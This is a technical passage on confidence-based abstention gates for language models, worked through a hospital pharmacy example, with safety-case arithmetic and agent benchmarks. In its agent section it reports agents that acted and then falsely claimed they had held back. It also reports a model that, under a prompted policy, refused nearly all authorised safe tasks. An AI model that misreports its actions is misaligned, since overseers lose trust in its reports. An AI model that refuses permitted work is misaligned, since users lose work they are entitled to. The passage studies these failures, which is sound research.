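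The loss is 0 for a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) for a wrong one, and (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) for abstaining, where α is the target error among answers. Lee and colleagues set λ to the square root of the number of questions. When λ is large, the loss is about 1 for a wrong answer and about α for abstaining, which matches Chow's loss function with α as the loss for abstaining.

This controls errors because the method's total loss can't be much more than the loss from withholding every answer. Results on adversarial bandits, the study of repeated choices with partial feedback, ensure that the total exceeds that of the best single threshold by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of questions, and the strictest threshold on the list withholds everything. If the error rate among released answers stayed well above α, each one would on average add more loss than abstaining, and the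 total would exceed that limit.

The theorem holds even if an opponent picks each question after studying the gate's past decisions, but its bound is loose at realistic scales. With 30,000 questions, a 10% target, 90% confidence and an answer rate of 70%, it bounds the error rate among answered questions at about 20%. Lowering the bound to 11% would take roughly three million questions.

In experiments, the method performed much better than its proof guarantees. Lee and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.1 8B, using agreement between sampled answers as the confidence score. When the questions switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, a harder set drawn from real web searches, the method still controlled GPT-5.4's error at a 10% target. Errors rose sharply after the switch for a version that learned about only one threshold at a time.

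The mix of questions still mattered. These are the errors among answers for streams of 60,000 questions with a 10% target:

| Share of harder questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sets mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sets mixed throughout | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4, easier set first | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easier set first | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

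Within each stream, the error was about 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one, whatever the proportions of the two. The method met its target only when a stream had enough easy questions to offset the hard ones. Similarly, a hospital's overall error rate could stay at 10% for months while the rate in its cancer ward was 20%.

The marks in this study came from a smaller language model that was given the correct answer and agreed with human markers on about 92% of a sample of answers. A pharmacist who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they may well give a fluent mistake a thumbs-up, which would train the gate to release more like it. Even with perfect marks, the gate gets feedback on an error only after the staff have read it.

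### Separate thresholds for known regimes

The officer could also prepare for several kinds of question in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for decision models, which are language models that give a probability to each option in a fixed list. The system uses a separate threshold for each known kind of input, or regime.

The system's risk score combines several signals, including the highest probability, the gap between it and the second highest, and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues trained the score to predict errors on familiar data and on two other data sets that stood in for future changes. They certified the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing.

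For each new input, the software measures how far the model's internal representation of the text is from stored examples of each regime. If the nearest regime is close enough, the software uses that regime's threshold. Otherwise, it treats the input as unknown and uses the stricter of the thresholds for the familiar data and the stand-in data. It also switches to this stricter threshold when a monitor detects a change in the stream of inputs.

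Within a known regime, the usual certificate holds if the calibration examples and later inputs are exchangeable. For the rest, Saeed and colleagues write that "no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts" and count failures instead. They tested two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine shifted data sets, with three training runs per model. That makes 27 tests for each model. These are the results at a target of 10%, where a test fails if the error among answers is above the target:

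| Gate | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: error | 0.6B: tests failed | 4B: answered | 4B: error | 4B: tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, one threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal sets with one candidate | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score, one threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full system with routing | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
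| Full risk score, stricter threshold for every input | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

The learned score helped the smaller model a lot. Routing hardly helped either model, because the threshold for unknown inputs was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Using the stricter threshold for every input gave the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule while analysing the results, so it needs a new test. At a 5% target, the full system had no failures only because it answered almost nothing.

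The distance measure can also miss a change completely. In one test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, which made every possible answer wrong. The text of each input was unchanged, so the system treated none of the inputs as unknown. On average, it still answered about 60% of them with either model.

Their stream monitors had a similar weakness. When only how often each option was correct changed, monitors based on confidence or on the distance measure detected the change in at most 1% of streams. A simple count of which options the model chose detected it in 95% to 99%.

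Labelled examples from a new regime made a large difference. After further training on several new data sets, thresholds certified elsewhere released no answers on CLINC150, a set of customer requests, half of which fitted none of the offered options. A threshold certified on 160 labelled requests from that set released 44.5% of answers with the smaller model and 67.0% with the larger one, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. But certification on so few examples was unreliable. On a set of financial news messages, 40% of the answers released with the smaller model were wrong, and 27% with the larger, though these rates come from only 5 and 22 answers.

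### Abstaining where possible rules disagree

In all these methods, the gate still compares a score or a candidate set with a cutoff. Learning theorists have developed another kind of trigger, which a one-dimensional example can illustrate.

Suppose a drug is safe up to some cutoff dose and unsafe above it. The labelled examples show that 10, 20 and 30 mg are safe and that 50 and 60 mg are unsafe. The true cutoff must be between 30 and 50 mg. A learning program picks 40 mg.

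Of 100 new doses, 70 are at most 30 mg, 12 are between 30 and 50 mg, and 18 are at least 50 mg. All cutoffs that fit the labelled examples classify 88 of these doses the same way, but the classification of the 12 between 30 and 50 mg depends on which cutoff is used. A gate that withholds answers on those 12 makes no errors, wherever the new doses came from.

A confidence score could behave differently. A smooth curve centred on 40 mg might give 33 mg a high chance of being safe, although the true cutoff could be 32 mg. Confidence might also be low for a dose of 400 mg because it is far from every example, even though it is unsafe under every possible cutoff.

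The certainty depends entirely on the assumption that there is a single cutoff. If doses below 5 mg were also unsafe, every possible cutoff would still classify 2 mg as safe, so the gate would release a wrong answer.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a general definition called PQ learning. *P* is the distribution of training inputs and *Q* is the distribution of new ones, which can be anything. The learner receives labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled examples from *Q*. It must produce a classifier and a set of inputs on which to answer, such that with probability at least 1 − δ,

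share of *P* withheld + share of *Q* answered wrongly ≤ ε.

The definition limits abstentions on *P* because no useful limit is possible for *Q*. If all the new inputs are unfamiliar, the model may be right to abstain on all of them.

For richer classes of rules, withholding every input on which possible rules give different answers would be too cautious. Suppose the unsafe doses form an interval of unknown position, and all the labelled doses are safe. The interval could lie in any gap between them, so possible rules give different answers for every new dose that falls in a gap. Goldwasser and colleagues instead look at where the new doses fall. Their gate withholds the new doses in any gap that contains more than *k* of them and answers "safe" for the rest. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the gate makes at most *k* errors.

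Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a classifier *h* that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier in the same class that also fits them but contradicts *h* on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If it contradicts *h* on more than a share ε of the new inputs, withhold the inputs where the two disagree, and search again among the rest.
4. Otherwise, stop and answer what is left.

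The proof assumes that the true rule is one of the candidates in the search. If no candidate differs from *h* on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, then the true rule doesn't either, so *h* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them.

The price is paid in withheld answers, and it depends on *d*, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. For a single cutoff, *d* is 1. Using *n* labelled and *n* new inputs, Rejectron withholds at most a share

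[(2*d*/ε) log₂(2*n*) + log₂(1/δ)] / *n*

of inputs of the old kind. With a cutoff rule, ε = 3%, δ = 10% and 1,000 examples, that limit is 73%. With 100,000 examples it is 1.2%. These are worst cases, and a gate for a single cutoff would usually withhold far less.

The theory also requires the true rule to belong to the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both old and new inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both the errors on new inputs and the abstentions on old ones stay below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this limit is 5%.

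Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier to recognise lower-case letters and another to tell new images from old ones, then abstained on the images that looked clearly new. Half of the new images were capitals in one test and near-identical copies of letters that the first classifier had misread in the other. With a suitable cutoff, the method made few errors in either test and abstained on few ordinary letters.

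For comparison, they used SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain from the training data alone. It handled the capitals well but failed on the copied mistakes. They report that 76.78% of its answers in that test were wrong, which can't be right for a test set that was half ordinary letters, because SelectiveNet abstained on only about a fifth of those. It failed on the copies because it doesn't examine the new inputs as a group, so if it answers one copy of a mistake, it answers all of them.

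Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, replaced the two separate limits with Chow's costs, where *c* is the price of abstaining. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the labelled examples, works out the highest cost that any of them could cause on the new inputs, and abstains so as to make this worst case as small as possible. The expected cost per new input is at most

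*c* × (distance between *P* and *Q*) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*,

where the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a cutoff rule with 1,000 examples, a distance of 0.2 and calls that cost a fifth as much as errors, the limit is 0.040 + 0.023, or about 0.06. The algorithm reaches it without knowing which inputs are unfamiliar.

Both algorithms rely on a routine that finds the best rule in the class for any labelled data, including contradictory data. Kalai and Kanade note that finding that rule is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for many simple classes.

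Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoided the difficult search by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their learner accepts or rejects the unlabelled test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error on the new distribution. It must also accept whenever the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. Both guarantees hold with high probability. In the dose example, the learner could count the new doses between 30 and 50 mg. If there were 5 among 1,000, it would accept, and at most 0.5% of its verdicts would be wrong. If there were 200, it would reject all 1,000.

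They gave efficient algorithms for rules such as halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The algorithms compare simple statistics of the new inputs, such as averages and correlations, with the values expected from the training distribution.

A learner of this kind may reject the whole test set because of a very small shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) presents algorithms that can accept a test set after a moderate shift because they first remove outliers that distort the statistics. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for PQ learning, where the learner abstains on only part of the test set. These results cover decision trees and combinations of halfspaces, again with standard training distributions such as the bell curve.

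### From simple rules to large networks

These last methods abstain based on disagreement between possible rules or a test on the new inputs. They don't use the model's reported confidence, so high confidence in a wrong answer can't prevent abstention. But their proofs depend on assumptions about the class of rules, and large networks fit those assumptions badly.

One difficulty with large networks is their flexibility. For a class with *d* equal to a billion, which is modest for a large network, and ε = 3%, Rejectron's limit on the share of answers withheld stays above 100% until there are about three trillion labelled examples. This limit is pessimistic, but a network that can fit the labelled questions and still give almost any answer to the new ones will contradict *h* everywhere, so the algorithm will withhold every answer.

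Engineers could train a second network to agree with the first on labelled questions and contradict it on new ones. If the second network contradicted the first on a new question about cancer, they would have a reason to withhold the answer. If it didn't, training might just have missed a network that would. Agreement among a few separately trained networks is also inconclusive, because networks that learned from similar text can share a mistake.

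The theory is hard to apply even to a small part of the gate, such as a probe that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. Such a probe is a halfspace, for which efficient algorithms exist. But if it reads 4,096 internal numbers, *d* is 4,097, and Rejectron needs about 75 million labelled answers to bring its limit down to 10%. The theory would also need a flat boundary that separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on both old and new questions. The probes that Phillips and colleagues tested had AUROCs well below 1, which gives no reason to expect such a boundary.

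The simplified method from the letter experiment is easier to adapt. The pharmacy could train a classifier to tell the ward's questions from the calibration questions and send the clearly new ones to the pharmacist. This would need no marked answers from the ward and would work even if the model were confident. However, it would not catch errors on questions that look familiar, and it has no guarantee without the assumptions of PQ learning. It could also leave the cancer ward with far fewer answers than everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven abstention can do harm and prefer collecting more representative training data where possible.

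The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What makes it abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Known ratio of new to old input frequencies, overlap, unchanged correct answers | Average set coverage on new inputs | More than one candidate in the set |
| Weighting by meaning | A batch of new questions, similar scores for similar questions | Average set coverage minus an unknown gap | More than one candidate in the set |
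| Adaptive conformal inference | The correct answer after every question | Set coverage in the long run | Sets that grew after misses |
| Online abstention with partial feedback | Accurate marks on released answers, a very long stream | Error among answers close to the target over the whole stream | Score below a threshold that moves with feedback |
| Thresholds for each regime | Labelled examples from each regime | A certificate in known regimes only | Risk score beyond the regime's threshold |
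| PQ learning | A known class that contains the true rule, new inputs, a costly search | Few errors on new inputs, few abstentions on old ones | Disagreement between rules that fit the labels |
| Abstention at a fixed cost | The same, plus a price for abstaining | A limit on the average cost | A worst case that costs more than abstaining |
| Testable learning | A simple class, a standard training distribution, new inputs | Low error if it accepts, acceptance if nothing has changed | A failed test on the whole set |
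| Tolerant algorithms | The same | The same, with acceptance after moderate shifts | A large shift, or outliers among the new inputs |

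## Using a confidence gate in a safety argument

The officer has a certificate for the questions she sampled and some weaker guarantees for the rest. She still has to turn these into a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus a clear and defensible argument that a system is safe in a particular operating context. Her certificate limits how many of the released answers are wrong, but safety engineers usually want to know how often a protective device fails when it has to act.

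### Failure on demand

A pressure switch has to act only when the pressure gets too high. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. For functions that face at most one demand a year, IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four integrity levels by the average probability of failure on demand:

| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
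| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

For an abstention gate, a demand is a question that the model would answer wrongly, and the gate fails if it releases the answer. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore the miss rate, which can be very different from the error among answers. For example, a model that gets 2% of questions wrong meets a 3% target for error among answers without a gate, but its miss rate is 100% because every wrong answer is released.

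The officer's five candidate thresholds show the same difference. The model would get 100 of her 1,000 calibration questions wrong, so each row below covers 100 demands. The last column gives the 90% Clopper-Pearson limit on the miss rate, for a threshold fixed in advance:

| Threshold | Answers released | Error among answers | Miss rate | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 1.0% | 2% | 5% |
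| 0.90 | 600 | 1.5% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.85 | 740 | 2.0% | 15% | 21% |
| 0.80 | 835 | 3.0% | 25% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 4.4% | 40% | 47% |

Fixed-sequence testing certified a threshold of 0.85 for a 3% error rate among answers, but at that threshold the gate may release a fifth of the model's errors. Only the 0.95 threshold has a limit below 10% on the share of errors released, and it sends 800 of the 1,000 questions to the pharmacist.

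The fallback can fail too. If the pharmacist mishandled one question in ten, the rate HSE gives as typical for people in industrial plants, the whole arrangement would fail on about 12% of demands (2% + 98% × 10%) even at the strictest threshold, which is outside the lowest band.

To rule out a failure rate with 90% confidence, a tester can use the same arithmetic as for an error-free certificate, but counts the model's errors instead of the gate's released answers:

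| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free demands | Labelled questions, if the model gets 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 22 | about 220 |
| 0.01 or more | 230 | about 2,300 |
| 0.001 or more | 2,302 | about 23,000 |

A single miss raises the second requirement from 230 demands to 388. The demands also have to arise as they do in use, so a tester can't reach 230 by writing trick questions. The gate may catch errors on those more or less often than errors on the pharmacy's own questions. A model that gets 1% of questions wrong needs ten times as many labelled questions to supply the same number of demands as one that gets 10% wrong.

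Paterson and colleagues show how to derive a target from the harm. For a car that has to recognise stop signs, they start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then allow for how many signs the car will pass over that distance. The officer could do the same. If the pharmacy handles 6,000 questions a month and the model would get 600 wrong, a hospital that tolerates six wrong answers a month on the screen needs a miss rate of at most 1%, which none of the five thresholds achieves.

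The integrity bands are only an illustration here, because they don't apply to a gate that faces about 20 demands a day. For functions that face more than one demand a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even the lowest level requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. With 200 questions a day, the gate at 0.85 would release about three wrong answers a day, or one every eight hours, which is 12,500 times the limit. If only one in a thousand of those answers could hurt a patient, the rate would still be more than ten times the limit.

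The standard's numerical targets also concern random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For software faults, the standard mainly prescribes how engineers should design and check the program. A high confidence score on a wrong answer resembles a software fault because it is likely to recur whenever someone asks the same question.

### One gap in training, two failures

Two layers of protection are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose the pharmacy adds a second model to check the first, and each alone would let through 25 of 100 wrong answers. If their failures were independent, about six would get past both. But if 20 of the 25 come from an error in a reference text that both models learned from, at least 20 get past both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two protections at once.

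A confidence gate is especially likely to fail together with the classifier it checks, because a single gap in training can produce both the wrong answer and the high score. An experiment in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, shows how bad this can be. The paper argues that a classifier in a critical system should omit an output rather than risk an error, and that engineers should prove that the classifier's probability of failure on demand is below a set limit.

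One test used records from a control system that sometimes leaked air or oil. The training data excluded the oil leaks, which made up about 12% of the test data. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, misclassified 12.57% of the test records. Withholding every prediction with a probability below 0.8 removed only 0.05% of the outputs, and 12.57% of the records still got a wrong label. The threshold missed over 99.9% of the errors. The error rate suggests that the classifier mistook nearly all the oil leaks for normal operation, with high confidence.

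The same cutoff of 0.8 had a very different effect on logistic regression, a simpler classifier, applied to records of network attacks. It withheld 62% of the outputs and cut the error from 24.47% to 1.70%. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety, even among classifiers that all report probabilities.

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, describe a similar design for automated driving, called a safety envelope. A monitor watches the neural network, using the network's own uncertainty as one of its signals, and switches to a verified fallback if it detects a fault. They say such a supervisor is possible only if the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable enough, so the design depends on the same evidence the officer is looking for.

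Their main safety measure, the remaining error rate, divides confident wrong outputs by all inputs. For the pharmacy's original gate at 0.80, that gives 25/1,000, or 2.5%. At the same gate, the error among answers is 3.0% and the miss rate is 25%. A reviewer who sees only "2.5%" could easily mistake it for a failure rate on demand. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, averaging several networks reduced the remaining error from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of correct outputs, but the miss rate could still be almost a third.

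### Triggers outside the model

The obvious remedy is a trigger that doesn't read the model's confidence. The pharmacy has several options:

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A dosing question arrives without the patient's weight | The weight is there but in the wrong unit |
| State check | The software can't confirm that the medication list is current | The hospital's database confirms a list that is out of date |
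| Input monitor | A question differs too much from those in the calibration set | The question looks familiar but the drug is new |
| Separate model | Another model gives a different answer | Both models learned the same mistake |

The officer can test the missing-data rule by deleting the weight from a question and checking that the question goes to the pharmacist. This shows that the software catches missing data, but not how many of the model's errors the rule covers, and the model can still get a complete question wrong.

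Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a similar example for a car's road-sign detector. Before a camera image reaches the detector, another component can reject it because it is too dark or noisy or because the camera is damaged, and the car can then enter a safe state. This check works even if the detector would have been confident, but it would let through a sharp picture of a sign that the detector never learned.

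Zoppi and colleagues placed an input monitor before the random forest that had missed the oil leaks, and the error fell from 12.57% to 0.12%. The monitor withheld 12.53% of the outputs, and over 99% of those would have been wrong. But the monitor was itself a classifier, trained to separate known inputs from unknown ones, and Zoppi and colleagues don't say where its examples of unknown inputs came from. If they included oil leaks, the result would be weak evidence that the monitor could catch a fault nobody had foreseen.

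The same kind of monitor was less selective on the network attacks. It cut the random forest's error from 12.33% to 2.38%, but 57% of the outputs it withheld would have been right. Input monitors did badly on pictures of fruit. Combined with a confidence cutoff, they removed up to 86% of the errors but withheld about three right answers for every wrong one. Zoppi and colleagues note that a monitor withholds needlessly when unknown inputs are hard to distinguish from known ones, or when the classifier could have handled the unknown ones.

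Combining triggers lowers the miss rate if each catches errors that the others miss. The officer has to measure the combined miss rate directly, because multiplying the separate rates is valid only if the triggers' misses are independent, which she can't take for granted.

### Agents that should have stopped

Stopping matters more when a language model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks such as changing a prescription or moving money, because its actions may be impossible to undo. Three studies from 2026 tested whether agents stop when they should, and all three examined conditions in the task rather than a confidence threshold.

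*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and another language model judges its final reply. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

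The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and declined 59.1% of those they should decline. A model that could do one task of a pair was no more likely to decline the other, and if anything was slightly less likely to.

In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had seen the evidence and carried on in 74% of the failures. A trigger outside the agent that checked the same evidence could have stopped some of them. Agents refused about as often when the task would change something (63.0%) as when it only asked for information (62.0%), so a designer can't count on them to be more careful when more is at stake. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent acted and then claimed that it had held back. An auditor has to read the log of actions, since the agent's own account may be false.

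Newer models vary widely in how often they decline impossible tasks. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 pairs of tasks in which a change to the environment made the second task impossible. GPT-6 Astra declined 81.7% of the impossible tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5 declined only 40.0%. Luo and colleagues then used the failures of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve the harness, the software around a model that manages its instructions, memory and tools. This raised GPT-6 Astra's figure to 91.7%. If each impossible task counts as one demand, GPT-6 Astra still failed on five of 60 demands. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 15%, so even this result doesn't establish a rate below 10%.

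For GPT-5.6 Luna, adding an instruction to abstain raised correct refusals from 61.7% to 68.3% but reduced completion of the possible tasks from 68.3% to 63.3%. The improved harness raised correct refusals to 83.3% and completion to 76.7%.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, compared instructions with enforcement. They base the trigger on the action's requirements instead of the model's confidence. Before any tool runs, a program outside the model checks that every required field is present, the system's state can be confirmed, and the user has authorised this particular action. If a check fails, the program blocks the action and names what is missing.

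They tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in staff administration and computer operations. In 120, the agent should have stopped, and in 24 it had everything it needed to proceed. Each model ran with no policy, with the policy written in its prompt, and with the program enforcing it. These are the results for four of the models, where "stopped" is the share of hazardous scenarios blocked and "completed" is the share of safe ones carried out:

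| Model | No policy: stopped | No policy: completed | Prompt only: stopped | Prompt only: completed | Enforced: stopped | Enforced: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 4.2% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 29.2% | 75.8% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 91.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

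With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o stopped more hazardous actions but completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, even though the user had authorised all 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more safe tasks with the policy than without it. A written instruction's effect on one model is therefore hard to predict from its effect on another. With enforcement, each of the seven models stopped between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous scenarios.

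Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that the remaining tenth comes from scenarios in which the agent refused in its own words and never called a tool, so the program had nothing to block. This tenth is not a miss rate, and the published figures don't show how many hazardous actions got through. The 144 scenarios are also less varied than 144 independent ones would be, because another model generated them as variations on 24 originals.

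The enforced gate also depends partly on a language model. A rule can find an empty field, but deciding whether "go ahead as we discussed" authorises a deletion takes judgement. A separate copy of GPT-4o, the guard, made that decision without access to the agent's reasoning. When the agent was also GPT-4o, both could have missed the same errors. The guard can also be made stricter or more lenient, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

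### What safety methods ask for

Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS, a six-stage method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. The stages start with the hazards of the whole system and end with the component's deployment. They developed the method mainly for components such as image classifiers, not language models, but two of its requirements apply directly to the pharmacy.

Whenever engineers turn a safety requirement into a numerical target for a model, they have to justify the conversion. In the stop-sign example, a requirement to detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames becomes a target on a standard accuracy measure, and the developers have to show that a model that meets the target also meets the requirement. "Score at least 0.85" needs the same kind of justification, which the labelled questions provide.

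AMLAS also requires monitors during use that match the description of the operating environment. If the component no longer meets its safety requirements, the wider system has to recover, for example by switching to another component or mode. A confidence gate could supply one signal for this purpose, but neither AMLAS's worked example nor Hawkins's example for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, uses the detector's own confidence to decide when to stop. Both base their safety arguments on evidence about the inputs, the data and the tested performance.

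Some hazards appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The developers had not foreseen this hazard and had to return to their original analysis. The pharmacy could face a similar hazard if an answer names the right interaction but omits a warning, and the people grading the calibration set count it as correct.

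### A claim a reviewer could accept

With all this in hand, the officer could replace "the gate is safe" with a narrower statement, such as this one:

> This claim covers questions about drug interactions from the pharmacy's present users, excluding the cancer ward. It applies to model version 4.1, prompt 12 and scoring program 3, whose fingerprints are on file. The software releases an answer only if its score is at least 0.85, and otherwise sends the question to the duty pharmacist. Two pharmacists marked the model's answers to 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and the pharmacy used the results to choose this threshold by fixed-sequence testing from five candidates listed in advance. The procedure has at most a 10% chance (δ) of returning a threshold at which more than 3% (α) of released answers are wrong. In a simulation on earlier data, it returned a threshold about two-thirds of the time,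 so up to 15% of the thresholds it returns could exceed that error rate. In the sample, the gate released answers to 74% of the questions, and 2.0% of those answers were wrong. It released 15 of the model's 100 wrong answers. The pharmacy claims no integrity level for the gate. Each month, a pharmacist marks 200 randomly chosen released answers. The pharmacy withdraws this claim and sends every question to the duty pharmacist if ten or more of those answers are wrong, if anyone changes the model, prompt, scoring program or reference documents, or if a new group of users joins.

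The estimate of two-thirds is roughly what the five thresholds imply if the sample rates are the true rates. Most of the risk comes from the first test, at 0.95. A reviewer who finds 15% too high can ask for a smaller δ and more labels.

The monthly check tests whether low scores still pick out wrong answers in use (claim D), which no test before launch can establish. If the true error rate among answers were 2%, a monthly sample of 200 would contain ten or more errors less than 1% of the time. If the rate had risen to 8%, the check would catch the rise about 96% of the time. But with 6,000 questions a month, staff could have received about 350 wrong answers by then. Checking smaller samples every week would shorten the delay, but it would cause more false alarms or require more marking.

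The number of calls to the pharmacist takes less work to collect, and the software can report it immediately. It isn't enough on its own, because calls can stay level while errors rise. The software should also record the answers it withholds, so that a pharmacist can mark some of them too. Without those marks, the officer can't update the miss rate or tell whether most of the answers the gate withholds are now right.

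### After a change

The claim lapses after a change because the officer tested a particular combination of model, prompt, score and threshold. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, similarly. An accelerator's state includes its beam energy, magnet currents, detector settings and whether people have access to the tunnel. Sakharov argues that safety can't in general be reduced to a separate limit on each quantity, because the parts affect one another and one cause can disable several. The whole combination must be safe, and so must the path from one combination to the next.

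The officer's threshold is one such quantity. If it stays at 0.85 when the vendor updates the model, it no longer implies the same thing about errors. A new prompt or a new set of reference documents can have the same effect. The order of updates also matters. If the new model goes live an hour before the new scoring program, the gate spends that hour applying a score fitted to the old model to the new model's answers.

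Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage whenever they update a component. Its example is a detector that has to run on a small computer in a car, where the software stores the network's weights with less precision. The design is the same, but the developers have to repeat the verification tests on the new hardware because the rounding could have changed the results.

Tests can also miss a hazard if the analysis behind them underestimated it. In September 2008, an electrical fault in the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers revised that worst case and the protective measures. The accelerator's ATLAS experiment also has a safety system that can shut down equipment independently of the routine controls. The pharmacy's nearest equivalent is a rule outside the model that sends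 certain questions, such as any about a drug missing from the calibration set, to a person whatever the confidence score.

Frequent updates make it more likely that some certificate will be wrong. If the vendor changes the model ten times and each new certificate has a 10% chance of being wrong (δ = 10%), the chance that at least one is wrong is 65%, even with fresh questions every time. With δ at 1%, it is just under 10%. Reusing the same 1,000 questions saves some work, but the developers may then adjust the system until it passes on those questions. To keep the certificate valid, a pharmacy therefore has to pay for new labels or accept fewer updates.
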